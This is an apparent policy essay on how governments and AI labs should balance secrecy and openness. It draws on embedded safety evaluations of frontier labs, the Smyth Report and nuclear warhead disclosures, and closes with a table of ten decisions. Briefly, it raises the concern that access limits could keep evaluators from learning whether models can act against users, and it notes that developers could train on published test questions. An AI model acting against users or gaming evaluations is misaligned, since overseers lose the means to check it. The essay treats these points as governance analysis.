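OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explain some of the scheme's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

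| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
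| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | What it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm what employees had said |

The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal models is the most worrying of these terms, because outsiders may not know that these models exist. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is some protection, though the committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing. OpenAI could let Transluce publish the results once a model is released or retired, when a rival would gain much less from them.

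The right to describe the limits has already proved useful. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo may have misunderstood the agreement, but under an ordinary confidentiality contract the public might never have heard about the dispute.

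All these schemes are voluntary, so a company can give less access next time to an evaluator that embarrasses it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Evaluators would be in a stronger position if a law guaranteed their access and their right to publish.

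### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US War Department released a long account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Smyth wanted citizens to be able to judge the policy questions the bomb raised. Groves also wanted the report to show the project's thousands of scientists that they could discuss anything in it and almost nothing else.

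Groves's advisers gave Smyth rules for choosing what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to be fairly harmless, meaning that competent scientists already knew it or could work it out, that it had no real bearing on making bombs, or that a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

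Smyth therefore explained the physics of the chain reaction and described in general terms how the project had made its uranium and plutonium. He left out most of the engineering, including how the plutonium bomb used explosives to crush its core.

An AI agency could adopt a similar rule and publish anything that a good university team could find out in, say, three months. The rule would clearly allow publication of CAISI's test results for models that anyone can download, but not the contents of its private tests or a leading laboratory's unpublished training methods, unless those methods were simpler than everyone assumed.

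The Smyth Report carried some risk because it confirmed which methods had worked, and that would have saved another country from some dead ends. A Russian translation appeared within months. It is hard to say how much the Soviet Union gained, because Klaus Fuchs had already told it much more about the bomb than the report did.

One deletion seems to have backfired, because withdrawing a published fact can show a rival which fact matters. The first version mentioned that fission products could "poison" a reactor and slow it down. Officials removed this from the next edition, but the Russian translation included it, so somebody in Moscow had apparently compared the two.

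Smyth's choices may also have misled Americans. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that people came to think of the bomb as a triumph of physics largely because the physics was the part Smyth could publish. Chemists and engineers had done much of the work. Likewise, if a government publishes models' hacking scores but says nothing about how laboratories protect the models, voters may conclude that the danger lies only in what the models can do.

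In 1946 Congress replaced the wartime system with the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is conceived, unless officials release it. Mark and Scher treat the act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They expect Congress would have to pass a new law, and so at least debate the rules in public. They also expect courts to presume that a ban on publishing private research is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A court could apply that standard to individual papers, but the government would find it very difficult to meet for AI research as a whole.

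### Warhead totals

In May 2010, the Obama administration announced that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile and published the totals for earlier decades. The government updated the figure for several years. The total for September 2017 was 3,822.

In 2019 the Trump administration refused to release the next figure for the US nuclear stockpile. The Biden administration published the missing figures in 2021, including a total of 3,750 warheads for September 2020. It then withheld new figures until 2024, when it gave a total of 3,748 for September 2023.

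During the first gap, the Federation of American Scientists used public information to estimate the stockpile at about 3,800, which was off by only about 1%. Russian intelligence could presumably do at least as well, so Premise 1 was almost entirely false. The secrecy mostly affected people who wanted an official number to cite in a debate about nuclear policy.

In *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, Korda accepts that details of how to build or acquire a weapon should stay classified. But he argues that vagueness about the size of an arsenal encourages other countries to assume the worst and arm themselves, much as Americans did during the missile gap. Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms-control official whom Korda quotes, calls it "nonsensical" to think that knowing the total would help a competitor defeat the United States. The outcome would depend on whether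 enough American weapons survived an attack to retaliate.

Wolfsthal's argument works best for a country with thousands of warheads. If a country had only twenty, an enemy that learned the total would know how many it had to destroy. Similarly, an AI laboratory with 500 security staff could publish that number and perhaps discourage thieves, but publishing it would encourage them if the laboratory had only three. A regulator should know the number in both cases.

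### Ten decisions

In the table below, "closed" means closed to the general public. Overseers with security clearances should be able to see every item, though they may not need a spy's name or an operation's date in advance. The case for closing an item depends on all five premises, so the table lists only the most important one for each closed item.

| Decision | How open | Premise that decides it | What stays secret, and until when |
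|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to race or pause | Open | 4 fails: a mistake could be disastrous | Negotiating limits, until talks end |
| Rules for restricting a model's release | Open | 2 fails: a rival can do little with them | Nothing |
| Criteria for early access | Open | 2 fails, for the same reason | Vulnerable partners' names, until general release |
| Budgets | Partly open | 5 fails: a total hides the individual projects | Spending on secret projects, until they end |
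| Incident reports | Partly open | 5 fails: the harm can be described without the method | The method, until others are protected |
| Red lines | Partly open | 5 fails: the line can be public while the monitoring is hidden | How the state watches the line, while it uses that method |
| Test questions | Closed | 2 holds: developers could train on them | The questions, until new ones replace them |
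| An unrepaired flaw | Closed | 2 holds: a thief could use it | The details, until the repair |
| An intelligence source | Closed | 4 holds: someone could die, and voters gain little from a name | The identity, often for decades |
| The timing of an operation | Closed | 5 holds: even a rough date is a warning | The date, until the operation is over |

Officials would probably object most to deciding in public whether to race or pause. If the United States announced a one-year pause, China would know how long it had to catch up, and if Washington announced a race instead, China might speed up too. These are real disadvantages, and a secret race might gain a few months before anyone noticed.

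A government can't persuade a rival to join a pause that the rival doesn't know about. A pause would also be hard to keep secret, because rivals could notice that new models had stopped appearing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin to warn him that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If racing is a mistake, nobody may be able to undo it, so the public should hear the alternatives first, which didn't happen with the hydrogen bomb. To decide openly, the government would have to give its reasons while people could still change its mind, but it wouldn't have to hold a referendum. It could still keep secret the shortest pause it would accept, as any negotiator would.

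A public debate about pace has already begun. White mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and has since proposed a legal limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Voters will struggle to judge such a limit without knowing how much AI already speeds up research, and most of the best evidence on that is in what Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Byrne's request for a confidential copy therefore matters much more than an ordinary dispute about trade secrets.

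Governments have more experience with publishing budgets. In 1997, after a lawsuit, the CIA disclosed that the United States was spending $26.6 billion a year on intelligence. The government soon made the total secret again, until a 2007 law required it to publish one every year. No obvious harm has followed. But a total hides individual projects only if it covers enough of them. If a small office's budget jumped from $50 million to $2 billion, a rival would know that something had changed. The government could instead publish the spending for the whole department and give the breakdown to the legislators who vote on the budget.

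California's SB 53 provides a starting point for incident reports. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

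There are so few frontier developers that an anonymised summary may either reveal the company or leave out the details that make the incident worth reading about. An annual summary could also arrive several model generations too late. It would be better to warn other laboratories privately, then publish a full account once they have protected themselves, as in coordinated disclosure. Companies might then hide more incidents, which is a serious objection where reporting is voluntary, but less so where failing to report is illegal and employees can report violations.

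A red line should be public and sit well short of the danger, for the reasons given in the discussion of deterrence.

Testers can publish their questions once they replace them, as exam boards do with past papers. Outsiders could then check whether the questions were good and whether earlier verdicts were fair. If a question depends on a flaw in real software, the testers should wait until users have had time to install the fix. They should withhold questions that would teach people how to build a weapon, even after retiring them.

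A laboratory can usually describe a flaw in its defences soon after repairing it, unless other laboratories still have the same flaw. If the repair needs a new building, the laboratory may have to keep the flaw secret for years, and a regulator should check regularly that construction is going ahead. Otherwise the laboratory could prolong the secrecy indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

Human sources need the longest protection, because a foreign government could punish them or their families long after they stop spying. American rules allow agencies to keep sources' identities secret for more than 50 years. But a government can often reveal what it heard through a bugged telephone once the target has stopped using the phone, provided it isn't still using the same technique elsewhere.

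The date of an operation normally stops being sensitive once the operation is over. A successful act of sabotage may be an exception, since the target might think its computers simply failed, and the saboteur may want to reuse the method. The officials who ordered the sabotage can always find a reason to delay disclosure, so somebody else should set the disclosure date before the operation starts, and only a court or a legislative committee should be able to postpone it.
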